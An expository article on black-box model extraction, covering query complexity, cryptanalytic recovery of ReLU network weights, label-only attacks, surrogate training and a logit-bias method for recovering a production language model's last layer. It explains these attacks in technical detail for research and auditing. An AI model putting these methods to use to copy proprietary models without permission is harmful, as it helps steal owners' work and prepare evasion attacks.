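# Black-box model extraction as an audit method and a security threat

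## What model extraction is and why auditors and attackers both use it

Model extraction means building a copy of a machine learning model, or recovering part of it, using only the outputs it returns for chosen inputs, without seeing its weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its behaviour), training data or code. Companies that sell access to AI models usually keep these on their own servers, and customers reach the model through an interface, most often an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The model behind the interface is called the target model, an input together with its output is a query, and the approximate copy is a surrogate.

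The idea of learning a model from its answers predates the services that made it a commercial problem. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) studied cloud services, including those of Amazon, Google and BigML, that let customers upload data, have a model trained on it and then request predictions. Some let the model's owner charge other people for each prediction. The researchers trained models in their own Amazon and BigML accounts, attacked them through the public interface, and produced copies that agreed with the originals on every input they tested. They listed three reasons someone might do this: to avoid paying for queries, to obtain private training data, and to learn how a spam or malware filter decides in order to evade it.

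Auditing is not on that list, but suppose an outside auditor wants to know whether a bank's credit model treats men and women alike, and the bank won't let them inspect the model. The auditor then starts from the same position as an attacker and has the same tools.

### The extraction pipeline

Most extraction follows four steps: choosing inputs, collecting the target model's outputs, training a surrogate on the input-output pairs, and testing the surrogate on inputs it was not trained on.

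The inputs can come from many sources. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that attackers used data similar to the target's training data, related images, unrelated images, or only synthetic images. For language models, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, distinguish between methods that draw questions from a fixed pool and methods that generate new ones, for instance by starting with a few seed questions and following up on the answers. An attacker can also choose inputs adaptively, choosing each new query where the current surrogate's predictions are least certain.

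The information a query returns depends on the model's interface. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) ranks classifier interfaces by how much they reveal. The least informative return only a label, such as "cat". More informative ones add the model's confidence in that label, then the confidence scores of the top few labels, then those of all labels. The most informative return logits, the raw scores that a model computes before turning them into probabilities. More informative outputs generally make a model easier to copy. Many commercial language models return only text.

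In the third step, the copier treats the target model's outputs as correct answers and trains the surrogate to reproduce them. This saves money because labelling data by hand is expensive, while the target model does it for the price of a query. The surrogate need not share the target's internal design. In the simplest version for language models, the copier fine-tunes a smaller model (continues its training) on the collected responses. More elaborate versions pair the target's response with the surrogate's own and train the surrogate to prefer the target's.

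Testing the surrogate requires fresh inputs. The copier can use questions with known answers to check whether the surrogate is right, but must query the target again to check whether the two models' answers match.

A copier can also solve for the parameters of some simple models by algebra, without any training, as Jagielski and colleagues did for small two-layer networks. Breaking into a server and taking the weights file is ordinary theft, not extraction. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) uses "extraction" more broadly, to cover recovering training examples and valuable prompts as well as copying a model's behaviour, though only copying the behaviour produces a surrogate.

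The training step in model extraction resembles distillation, in which developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. They commonly use it to compress a large network into a small one. The teacher's owner usually does the distilling and can look inside the teacher, but some forms of distillation need only the outputs of a finished teacher. Oliynyk and colleagues note that these forms carry over directly to model stealing. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a company statement accusing three rival laboratories of copying its Claude models, calls distillation widely used and legitimate, and says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions for customers. The procedure can be identical in the lawful and the disputed case, which differ in whether the teacher's owner has given permission.

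### Accuracy, fidelity and exact equivalence

A surrogate can be good in more than one sense. Write $f$ for the target model, $\hat f$ for the surrogate, and $x_1, \dots, x_N$ for test inputs with correct answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$. Then

- task accuracy is the share of test inputs for which $\hat f(x_i) = y_i$, so that the surrogate is right;
- fidelity is the share for which $\hat f(x_i) = f(x_i)$, so that the surrogate agrees with the target, right or wrong;
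- functional equivalence holds if $\hat f(x) = f(x)$ for every possible input $x$, tested or not.

The first two measures differ because the target model makes errors. Suppose a bank's model decides on 100 loan applicants, 50 men and 50 women, and that 30 in each group would repay. The model approves all 30 men who would repay but only 20 of the 30 women who would, and it refuses everyone else. An outsider builds three surrogates of this model. The last column of the table gives the demographic parity gap, the difference in approval rates between men and women.

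| Model | Men approved | Women approved | Task accuracy | Fidelity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 90% | – | 20 points |
| Surrogate A: approves everyone who would repay | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 100% | 90% | 0 |
| Surrogate B: repeats every decision of the target | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 90% | 100% | 20 points |
| Surrogate C: refuses 5 more reliable men and 5 more reliable women | 25 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 80% | 90% | 20 points |

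Surrogate A is accurate but unfaithful. A rival lender would want it because its lending decisions are better than the original's. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) illustrates this with lines drawn through a scatter of points. A thief who wants the model for its usefulness needs task accuracy, and so prefers a line that sorts the points correctly, even where the original line gets them wrong.

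Jagielski and colleagues contrast theft with reconnaissance, in which the attacker copies a model to prepare for a further attack. With a surrogate on their own machine, the attacker can inspect every part of it and search for adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that flip the output. Those that work on the surrogate have a fair chance of working on the target. RAND's *Model Extraction* describes stolen copies as "training ranges" for this purpose. The attacker needs a copy with the same weaknesses as the target, so an improved copy doesn't help. The goal is fidelity, which matters more on altered inputs than on ordinary ones.

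Their taxonomy covers only adversaries, but it can be extended to auditors, who also need fidelity because an audit is about the target model's behaviour, including its mistakes. An auditor who examined surrogate A would wrongly report that the bank treats men and women equally. Fidelity should be measured on the population that the model actually serves, but the overall figure is not quite enough. A and C both agree with the target on 90% of applicants, yet A erases the gap between men and women because all its disagreements concern women, while C preserves it because its disagreements fall evenly on the two groups.

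Functional equivalence would satisfy both the auditor and the reconnaissance attacker, but training a surrogate is a poor way to reach it. Jagielski and colleagues tested the limit by assuming a copier who knows everything about the original's training, including the data. They trained the same network repeatedly on Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of small clothing images. Models that differed only in the random choices made during training agreed on 93.4% of test images, but on only 67.1% of adversarial examples and 60.2% of random noise inputs. Fixing the random choices raised agreement on test images to just 93.7%, because graphics processors' arithmetic varies slightly from run to run. These results come from one small dataset and a model that was about 90% accurate, so the limit may well differ for other models. The lower agreement on unusual inputs is more troubling for anyone who wants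 a surrogate for studying rare failures. The researchers also proved that checking whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard (no known method does it efficiently in all cases), even with access to both sets of weights.

In many networks, queries alone cannot recover the exact weights. Doubling the weights leading into a neuron and halving those leading out leaves every output unchanged, so no set of queries can distinguish the two versions.

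Fidelity needs a looser definition for language models, since two models seldom produce the same paragraph word for word. Liu and colleagues measure how similar the texts are with BERTScore, where a higher score means a closer match. They copied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model whose weights are public, into a smaller model from the same family, using 1,000 queries per method. Model Leeching, which keeps only the answer parsed from each response, produced a surrogate with 61.1% average task accuracy and a similarity of 0.073. QEDKS, which trains on complete responses, produced one with 59.1% accuracy and a similarity of 0.349. The two surrogates were nearly equal in accuracy, but the QEDKS surrogate imitated the target's text much more closely.

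### Levels of access

Whoever copies the model works with what software testers call black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapts the testers' vocabulary to AI and adds two terms of its own.

Black-box access lets a person submit inputs of their choice and study the outputs, which is enough to run test sets and try out attacks by hand or by automated trial and error. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, or some of its activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to an output). White-box access exposes everything, including weights, activations and gradients (which show how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly), and allows fine-tuning. An auditor with this access can compute attacks directly from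 the gradients, study the internal mechanism behind a behaviour, or train the model further to see whether it has a dormant dangerous ability.

De facto white-box access lets an auditor run any of those analyses on the model and receive the results without getting a copy of the weights. Outside-the-box access covers the model's history and surroundings, including its documentation, source code, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results. It can accompany any of the other levels of access, and it lets an auditor trace a fault to the decision that caused it.

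Researchers draw the line between black-box and grey-box access in different places. Tramèr and colleagues attacked services that returned precise confidence values with each label, and they called this black-box access because the interface offered it to every customer. Casper and colleagues count access to a language model's sampling probabilities as grey-box. A "black-box" extraction result from the security literature may therefore rely on more information than a "black-box" auditor of a chatbot receives.

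### External audits and the limits on them

Casper and colleagues define an audit broadly, as a structured evaluation of how well a model and the methods behind it meet stated criteria. An audit is external if someone other than the developer conducts it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a narrower definition for the most capable general-purpose systems. It uses "assessment" as the general term for both evaluation, which measures properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it, and verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true. A frontier AI audit does both to a rigorous standard and relies on deep, secure access to non-public information. By that definition, someone who only queries a public chatbot is conducting an assessment rather than an audit. Researchers on algorithmic fairness use the word "audit" more loosely, even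 when they can only query the system.

Some audits are required by law. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, cite New York City's Local Law 144, which mandates bias audits of automated decision systems, and auditing requirements in the European Union's Digital Services Act and AI Act. But much of the outside testing of the most capable models happens because the developer has agreed to it, on terms the developer can shape. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators of these models had only black-box API access, usually the same access as any customer.

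*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) groups companies' reasons for limiting access to their models under security and capacity. An evaluator with grey-box access might work out commercially secret details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it returns. An evaluator allowed to fine-tune the model or examine its safety filters learns things that would help an attacker if they leaked. Evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Safeguards against these risks take staff time, which developers may not have to spare before a release. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage the risks with measures familiar from other industries, but meanwhile many auditors work by querying models.

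Some auditors build a surrogate of the model they are auditing. Ajarra and Basu divide fairness audits into those that estimate a disparity directly from the model's answers and those that first reconstruct the model and then measure the disparity in the reconstruction. The second kind involves model extraction, whatever the auditor's motive, and produces a copy that a competitor or an attacker might want.

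A model's provider can see the queries and the account that sent them, but not their purpose. Ten thousand loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and income could come from a regulator looking for discrimination or from a rival lender mapping the bank's decision rule. Anthropic gives a typical prompt from the copying campaigns it describes, a request for careful data analysis with complete reasoning, and acknowledges that it "may seem benign on its own". The company relied on volume, repetition and coordination between accounts to recognise it as part of a campaign. But auditors also send repetitive queries in bulk, because they vary one detail at a time to isolate its effect. When Anthropic tightened its identity checks in response to the campaigns, the accounts affected included those of security research programmes, which impostors had been using as cover.

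## How many queries it takes to copy a model

Query complexity is the number of queries a copier needs to reach a stated goal with a stated error and confidence. It matters to both copiers and providers, because providers charge for queries and may notice customers who send too many. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) defines it for a known family of models, such as all linear classifiers, and a chosen measure of the error between copy and target. An attack has complexity $q$ and confidence $\gamma$ if, for every possible target in the family, $q$ queries produce a copy with error at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $\gamma$. For the simplest families, $q$ is a few dozen. Near-exact copies of small neural networks take tens of thousands to millions of queries, while rough copies of much larger networks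 can take fewer.

### Models that return probabilities

Logistic regression is a common model for yes-or-no decisions. It multiplies each of $d$ input features by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and converts the total into a probability:

$$f(x) = \sigma(w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_d x_d + \beta), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Anyone who sees the probability $p$ can recover the total, which is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the $d+1$ unknown numbers. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that $d+1$ queries are necessary and sufficient, as long as no equation follows from the others.

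Take a lender's model with two features. Three queries recover it:

| Input | Probability returned | Total, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | $\beta = -1$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | $w_1 + \beta = 1$, so $w_1 = 2$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | $w_2 + \beta = -2$, so $w_2 = -1$ |

The copier can now predict the model's output for inputs they never sent. For (3, 2), the total is 6 − 2 − 1 = 3, so the lender's model should return 0.953. Three queries are enough whether the lender trained the model on a hundred past loans or a million.

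On a range of mostly public datasets, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and 113 at most, to copy models that choose between two outcomes. This cost less than $0.10 at Google's prices of the time. Models with more than two outcomes have a separate set of weights for each, and the equations are no longer linear, so the copier has to solve them numerically. For one such model with 530 unknowns, a copy made with 530 queries matched its decisions on every input tested. A small neural network with 2,225 unknowns was harder to copy. With 1,112 queries, the copy matched 98.2% of the network's decisions on test data, and with 11,125 it matched 99.96%. A numerical solver can find a solution that nearly fits the observed outputs but isn't the original network, and extra queries make that less likely.

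Decision trees don't fit this scheme, because their output stays constant over a whole region of inputs and then jumps. A tree puts an input through a series of tests ("income above 30,000?") until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The confidence value often differs from leaf to leaf, so it shows which leaf an input has reached. Tramèr and colleagues used this to recover the tests, varying one feature at a time to find where the value changed. A credit-scoring tree with 26 leaves took 1,722 queries, or 1,150 when they also sent inputs with missing features, which the service accepted.

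### Models that return only a label

Now suppose the lender's model returns only "approve" or "refuse", approving whenever the probability is at least one half. The answer changes along the line $2x_1 - x_2 = 1$, and the copier can find that line by binary search. The model refuses (0, 0) and approves (3, 0), so the line crosses somewhere between them. The copier tries the midpoint, (1.5, 0), which the model approves, then (0.75, 0), approved, then (0.375, 0), refused, then (0.5625, 0), approved. After four queries the crossing must lie between 0.375 and 0.5625. (It is at 0.5.)

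Each query halves the interval, so narrowing it from length $L$ to $\varepsilon$ takes about $\log_2(L/\varepsilon)$ queries. Twelve queries locate this crossing to within a thousandth, and 22 locate it to within a millionth. A search along a second path gives another crossing, and two points determine the line. With $d$ features, the copier needs about $d$ crossings, so the total number of queries grows roughly as $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$.

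An auditor who sees only labels cannot recover the scale of the weights. A model with weights 4 and −2 and bias −2 would make the same decisions as the lender's but give different probabilities. This matters if the auditor wants to know how close the refused applicants came to getting a loan, and not only who gets one.

Tramèr and colleagues found that line searches of this kind took about 2,050 queries on average, roughly 50 times as many as solving equations. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a more efficient algorithm, which chooses each input to rule out as many of the remaining candidate models as possible. For a handwritten-digit classifier with 64 features, 900 queries brought the distance between the true and recovered weights (both scaled to length one) below 0.0001. Those queries cost $0.09 at Amazon's prices, so withholding probabilities makes a linear model more expensive to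 copy, but still very cheap.

Learning theorists studied this problem long before anyone sold predictions. In their terms, a learner makes a membership query when it chooses an input and asks for its label. Dana Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) is a standard reference. The wider field, in which an algorithm picks the examples it wants labelled, is called active learning. Chandrasekaran and colleagues observed that any active learning algorithm that makes up its own inputs is also an extraction attack, with the same number of queries and the same confidence. Other active learning algorithms may choose only among examples drawn from the real population. An attacker can ignore that restriction, but an auditor may have to respect it if the company objects to findings about applicants who could not exist.

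Choosing inputs greatly reduces the number of queries needed. Suppose a model approves everyone whose score exceeds some unknown threshold. Finding the threshold with error $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ random examples, but only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ queries with binary search. For an error of one in a thousand, that is roughly a thousand random examples compared with ten chosen ones.

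For more complicated families, the number of queries depends partly on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures a family's flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs that models in the family can label in every possible combination of yes and no. For example, straight lines in a plane can split three points in all eight ways if the points don't lie in a row, but they can't split any set of four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is three. A copier needs more answers to identify one member of a more flexible family.

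The other quantity, the disagreement coefficient $\theta$, measures how widely across the input space candidates already close to the target still disagree with one another. After each answer, the copier can discard every candidate that contradicts it, so a further query is informative only where the surviving candidates disagree. In the threshold example, that is only inside the shrinking interval. If $\theta$ is small, the copier can concentrate its queries on a narrow region.

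Chandrasekaran and colleagues quote bounds for the case in which even the best model in the family gets a share $\nu$ of the answers wrong. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a copier who takes examples as they come needs about $D(\nu+\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ of them to get within $\varepsilon$ of that model's error rate, where $D$ is the family's VC dimension. A copier who chooses which examples to query needs about $D\theta\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $\theta$ is the disagreement coefficient. With $\nu = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these come to $600D$ and $25D\theta$. The advantage of choosing shrinks as the answers get noisier, and a large $\theta$ can remove it.

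Copying a model exactly can take many queries even when its family has a low VC dimension. For example, a family might contain one model that approves all $N$ applicants and $N$ others that each refuse exactly one. Its VC dimension is one, yet a copier who wants certainty has to query every applicant, because any they skipped could be the one refused. The star number, which Ajarra and Basu extend to comparisons between groups of people, counts how many inputs a family can single out in this way, and here it is $N$. A copier who can tolerate one wrong decision in $N$ needs no queries and can approve everybody. Rare exceptions therefore take many queries to find, which is a problem for auditors, who often want to find them.

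### Recovering a neural network from its kinks

Many neural networks consist of ReLU neurons (rectified linear units). Such a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is therefore made up of linear pieces joined at kinks, and each kink is where one neuron switches on or off.

Take a network with a single neuron that has the lender's weights, followed by an output weight of 3:

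$$f(x) = 3\max(2x_1 - x_2 - 1,\ 0).$$

Along the $x_1$ axis, the output is zero up to 0.5 and then rises by 6 per unit. The copier finds the kink by binary search, comparing slopes instead of labels and estimating each slope from two neighbouring queries. At the kink, the slope changes by 6 in the direction of $x_1$ and by −3 in the direction of $x_2$, so the neuron's weights are in the ratio 2 to −1. If the weights are 2 and −1, the bias must be −1, because the neuron's total is zero at (0.5, 0). The overall scale makes no difference, since the next layer's weights can compensate for it.

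Other neurons contribute the same slope on both sides of the kink, so they cancel when the copier subtracts one slope from the other. But a neuron that switches on at the kink produces the same change of slope as its mirror image, which switches off there, so the copier still has to find each neuron's sign.

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli et al., 2018) proves that about $dh\log h$ queries are enough to copy a network with $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $h$ neurons. Any method needs at least on the order of $dh$ queries, because the network has that many weights. The theorem covers networks without biases and requires the neurons' weight vectors to be linearly independent, so there can be no more neurons than inputs.

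Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, addressed the further problems that deeper networks cause. Their attack recovers the first layer, strips it off mathematically and repeats the procedure on what remains. The copier doesn't know at first which layer a kink belongs to. But two kinks from the same first-layer neuron give the same weights, while kinks from deeper layers give results that don't match, so the copier keeps the kinks whose weights match. Beyond the first layer, about half of the neurons feeding into any neuron are off at a given input, which hides the corresponding weights, so the copier has to combine results from several kinks to get the full set. Rounding errors also grow with depth. An error of one in a million in the first layer became one in ten thousand in the second and could ruin the third, until the researchers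 added a step that refines each layer's estimate before moving on.

| Network (inputs, hidden layers, output) | Parameters | Queries | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 66,000 | 310 |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 92 |
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 600,000 | 24 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 30 |

Copying the largest network took under an hour, and the copy was functionally equivalent for practical purposes, with outputs that differed from the original's by at most 0.00000003 on any input.

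Finding the signs was the bottleneck because Carlini and colleagues generally had to try every combination in a layer, and a layer of 256 neurons has $2^{256}$ combinations. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) avoided this search in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. They nudge the input in a direction that strongly affects one neuron and barely affects the rest. If the neuron is on, the nudge changes the output, and if it is off, the neuron blocks the nudge. Comparing nudges in both directions from a kink shows which side turns the neuron on, and repeating the test at about 200 inputs makes the result reliable. With a separate method for the last hidden layer, the whole attack takes polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows as a fixed power of the network's size instead of doubling with every neuron. On an image classifier with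 eight hidden layers and 1.2 million weights, they found all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer, though the experiment covered only the sign step.

These results rest on assumptions that few commercial services satisfy. Carlini and colleagues assumed that the copier knows the network's architecture, can submit any numbers as inputs and receives the complete output, computed with 64-bit precision. They regarded only the assumption that the network is piecewise linear as fundamental, because the attack relies on kinks, which a smooth function lacks. Later researchers have been removing the restrictions. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) extends polynomial-time attacks to a variant of ReLU and to interfaces that return only the top few scores. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting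 CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) address cases where the copier doesn't know the architecture. Asselineau and colleagues presented a paper on networks with "non-linear activations" at CRYPTO 2026, so the need for kinks may be weakening too.

Low precision remains a serious obstacle because numbers stored in 16 bits carry about three significant digits, too few to capture the tiny differences that reveal a kink. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) describes the polynomial-time attacks as limited to relatively small or simple networks, typically with 64-bit arithmetic, and concludes that they don't apply to the larger 16-bit image networks it studies.

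### What explanations give away

Some systems explain a decision by showing which features mattered. For images, a common explanation is the saliency map, which in its simplest form is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. An ordinary query returns one or a few numbers, while a query that returns a gradient gives $d$ numbers, one for each input value.

For the lender's model at (0, 0), the gradient is (0.393, −0.197). Dividing it by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.197, gives the weights 2 and −1, and the probability gives the bias as before. One answer that includes the gradient therefore replaces three that don't. For the one-hidden-layer networks in their theorem, Milli and colleagues proved that about $h \log h$ gradient queries are enough, a number that doesn't depend on $d$.

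They also tried gradients on networks that their theorem doesn't cover, by training a surrogate to match the target's gradients as well as its outputs. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary queries. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the same design needed 100 gradient queries, compared with 10,000 ordinary ones. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, using gradients reduced the number of queries only tenfold. Blurring the gradients with a technique that makes saliency maps easier to read barely protected the model. The experiments measured task accuracy, not fidelity.

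Ajarra and Basu cite Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which entitles someone refused a loan by an AI system to an explanation. A sentence naming the main reason for the refusal reveals far less about the model than a gradient does, so the amount revealed depends on the form of the explanation.

### Networks that return only labels

A network that returns only a label, such as "dog" or "car", does not reveal its slopes. The copier can still find points on the boundary between two labels, as with the lender's line, but this boundary bends wherever a neuron switches. In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) showed that these bends contain enough information to rebuild the network. Their attack takes about $d \times 2^n \times \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ queries for $n$ neurons. They recovered networks with up to 100,000 parameters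 within several hours on a single processor core, but the query bound doubles with each additional neuron, so it is manageable only for networks with few neurons.

At Eurocrypt 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues presented a label-only attack that they said ran in polynomial time. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) argue in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that it does not always do so, because some neurons are almost always on. Such a neuron contributes to every output but rarely produces a bend, and a single one can stop the attack unless the copier recovers its parameters. The copier could look for an input that switches the neuron off, but such inputs become exponentially harder to find as the network gets deeper.

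Canales-Martínez and colleagues had considered the same kind of neuron in the easier setting with full outputs and thought it harmless. They argued that the next layer would absorb its nearly linear behaviour, and they found only always-off neurons in their trained networks, never always-on ones. It is therefore important to know how often the problem arises in trained networks. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up a slow step of the Eurocrypt attack by several orders of magnitude on fully connected networks and LeNet-5, an image classifier that is tiny by present standards.

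### Families that resist copying

Some hardness results offer less protection against copying than they seem to. Blum and Rivest proved in the early 1990s that it is NP-hard to decide whether a three-neuron network can fit a fixed list of inputs and outputs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues point out that this result probably does not hinder copiers who choose their own inputs. It is relevant to someone who has only a log of past decisions, as an auditor might, but the theorem concerns the worst possible log, and ordinary logs may be easier to fit.

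Carlini and colleagues cite work showing that networks with random weights become exponentially harder to learn as they get deeper, for any algorithm that relies on statistical queries, which return averages over many inputs. The theorem does not cover the kink attacks, because they use individual answers at precisely chosen points.

The strongest protection comes from cryptography. A model that computed a good cipher could not be copied efficiently, because anyone may query such a cipher as often as they like without learning its key. Carlini and colleagues argue that this should not reassure model owners, because cryptographers needed decades to design functions that withstand chosen queries, whereas developers train networks to be accurate. An accurate model usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs, and a copier can exploit that regularity.

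### Approximate copies of larger networks

Most people who copy a large network train a surrogate instead of recovering the exact weights. No theorem gives the number of queries this takes, which depends mainly on what they already know about the target's data. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) compare two ways of copying a CIFAR-10 classifier. An attacker who has no relevant images and generates synthetic ones needs about 20 million queries, while an attacker who has 3,000 images like those in the training set needs only 3,000. They estimate that a random input to such a model has a 0.00001% chance of resembling the images it was built for, so a copier without knowledge of the target's data wastes almost every query.

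They conclude that people often exaggerate the threat. Labelling the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10 by hand would cost about $2,400, so an attack that takes 20 million queries saves money only if each query costs less than $0.00012. Attackers who already have suitable images could pay up to $0.80 per query and still save money, but they have already borne much of the cost of building a model. The argument applies best to someone who just wants a cheap classifier. It applies less to an auditor, or to an attacker preparing to evade the model, because both need a copy of that specific model.

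In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) weaken the premise that relevant data is scarce. They attacked three CIFAR-10 classifiers with 5 to 21 million parameters, using 1,000 to 45,000 queries that returned only labels. When they had no real images, they generated some with a diffusion model, a publicly known kind of image generator. The generator in effect supplied the missing knowledge of what the images should look like. The resulting surrogates performed about as well as those from earlier attacks without data, with roughly a hundredth of the queries.

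That is at most one query for every 470 parameters of the largest network, whereas Carlini and colleagues used dozens of queries per parameter. The drawback of using fewer queries is that surrogates reproduce the target's correct answers much better than its mistakes, as Oliynyk and colleagues found.

### Language models

The theorems about kinks don't apply to frontier language models. Their attention layers are not piecewise linear, and customers submit words, which they can't adjust by tiny amounts. The models usually compute with 16 bits or fewer, and many services return only text. Even without these obstacles, at 30 queries per parameter, copying a model with 70 billion parameters would take about two trillion queries.

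Ajarra and Basu cite a proof by Liu and Moitra (2025) that an algorithm can learn a low-rank language model in polynomial time from conditional queries. In a conditional query, someone fixes the opening of a text and observes how the model continues it, much as a customer does with a prompt.

Low rank is a property of the table that has a row for every possible opening and a column for every possible continuation, where each entry is the probability that the model continues that opening in that way. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about $10^{47}$ rows for openings of length ten alone. The table has rank $r$ if $r$ suitably chosen rows are enough to build all the others by adding and subtracting multiples of them. A standard example is a hidden Markov model, an older kind of text model that moves among a fixed number of internal states. With ten states, its rank is at most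 ten, because the opening affects the continuation only through the probability of being in each state. When the rank is low, a copier who learns a few informative rows can reconstruct the rest of the table.

The theorem guarantees that a frontier model can be copied efficiently only if the model's table has low rank, and the proof doesn't show that it does. A frontier model can recall a name from a thousand words earlier or continue a mathematical proof, so an enormous number of openings may lead to distinct sets of continuations. A polynomial number of steps can also be impractically large. If it grew with the cube of the rank, a rank of 10,000 would mean $10^{12}$ steps.

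The last layer of a real language model typically computes tens of thousands of logits from a much shorter list of internal numbers. This bottleneck limits the rank of the logits for the next word piece, and researchers have used it to recover the last layer of a commercial model. But Liu and Moitra's theorem requires low rank in the probabilities of whole continuations, which low rank in the logits does not imply because the step from logits to probabilities is not linear.

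## What can be copied from a commercial language model

Outsiders have recovered a close equivalent of the last layer of some commercial language models, though not its exact weights, by querying them through interface features that providers have since restricted. To copy more, they have to train another model to imitate the target's answers, which reproduces some of its behaviour but reveals none of its weights.

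### Recovering the last layer

The attacks on small networks start at the input and work inwards. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, started at the output instead. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From a prompt $p$ it computes a list of $h$ numbers, the hidden vector $g(p)$. Its last layer multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix $W$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and so produces a logit for each possible next token:

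$$z(p) = W\,g(p).$$

The length $h$ is the model's hidden width, which is much smaller than the vocabulary. The first LLaMA models, which Meta released in 2023, have widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

A toy model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden width of two. The copier sees only the logits, which are in the last three columns.

| Token | Row of $W$ | Prompt 1, hidden vector (2, 1) | Prompt 2, hidden vector (1, 3) | Prompt 3, hidden vector (3, −1) |
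|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| ran | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| sat | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| the | (−1, 2) | 0 | 5 | −5 |

For every token, the logit for prompt 3 is twice the logit for prompt 1 minus the logit for prompt 2. Any further prompt would also give a weighted sum of the first two columns, because every pair of numbers is a weighted sum of (2, 1) and (1, 3). The rank of the stacked outputs therefore stays at two, the hidden width, however many more prompts the copier sends.

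In practice, rounding errors make every column slightly independent of the rest, so the copier uses singular value decomposition, a standard procedure that measures how much each independent direction contributes, and counts the directions before the contributions suddenly drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model of width 2,048, the count stopped growing once the researchers had sent slightly more than 2,048 prompts. They tried six open models and came within one of the true width on five. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the attack found 757 instead of the nominal width of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

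The same outputs also reveal $W$ up to multiplication by an unknown matrix. In the toy example, the columns for prompts 1 and 2 form a five-by-two matrix that equals $W$ multiplied by an unknown two-by-two matrix. The copier cannot determine this unknown matrix from the logits, because a different $W$ with correspondingly adjusted hidden vectors would produce the same logits. For a real model, the unknown matrix is $h \times h$.

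No commercial service that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a number to the logits of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias, which is useful for banning or encouraging particular words. A copier can add a large bias $B$ to four tokens at once, which pushes them into the top five beside the token $R$ that was already the most likely. If $y_i$ and $y_R$ are the log-probabilities returned for a biased token and for $R$, then

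$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B,$$

because the term that makes the probabilities add up to one is the same for both and cancels. Each query thus yields four logits, measured relative to $R$. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one prompt takes 25,000 queries. Finding only the width is cheaper, since the copier needs logits for slightly more tokens than the width and can ignore the rest.

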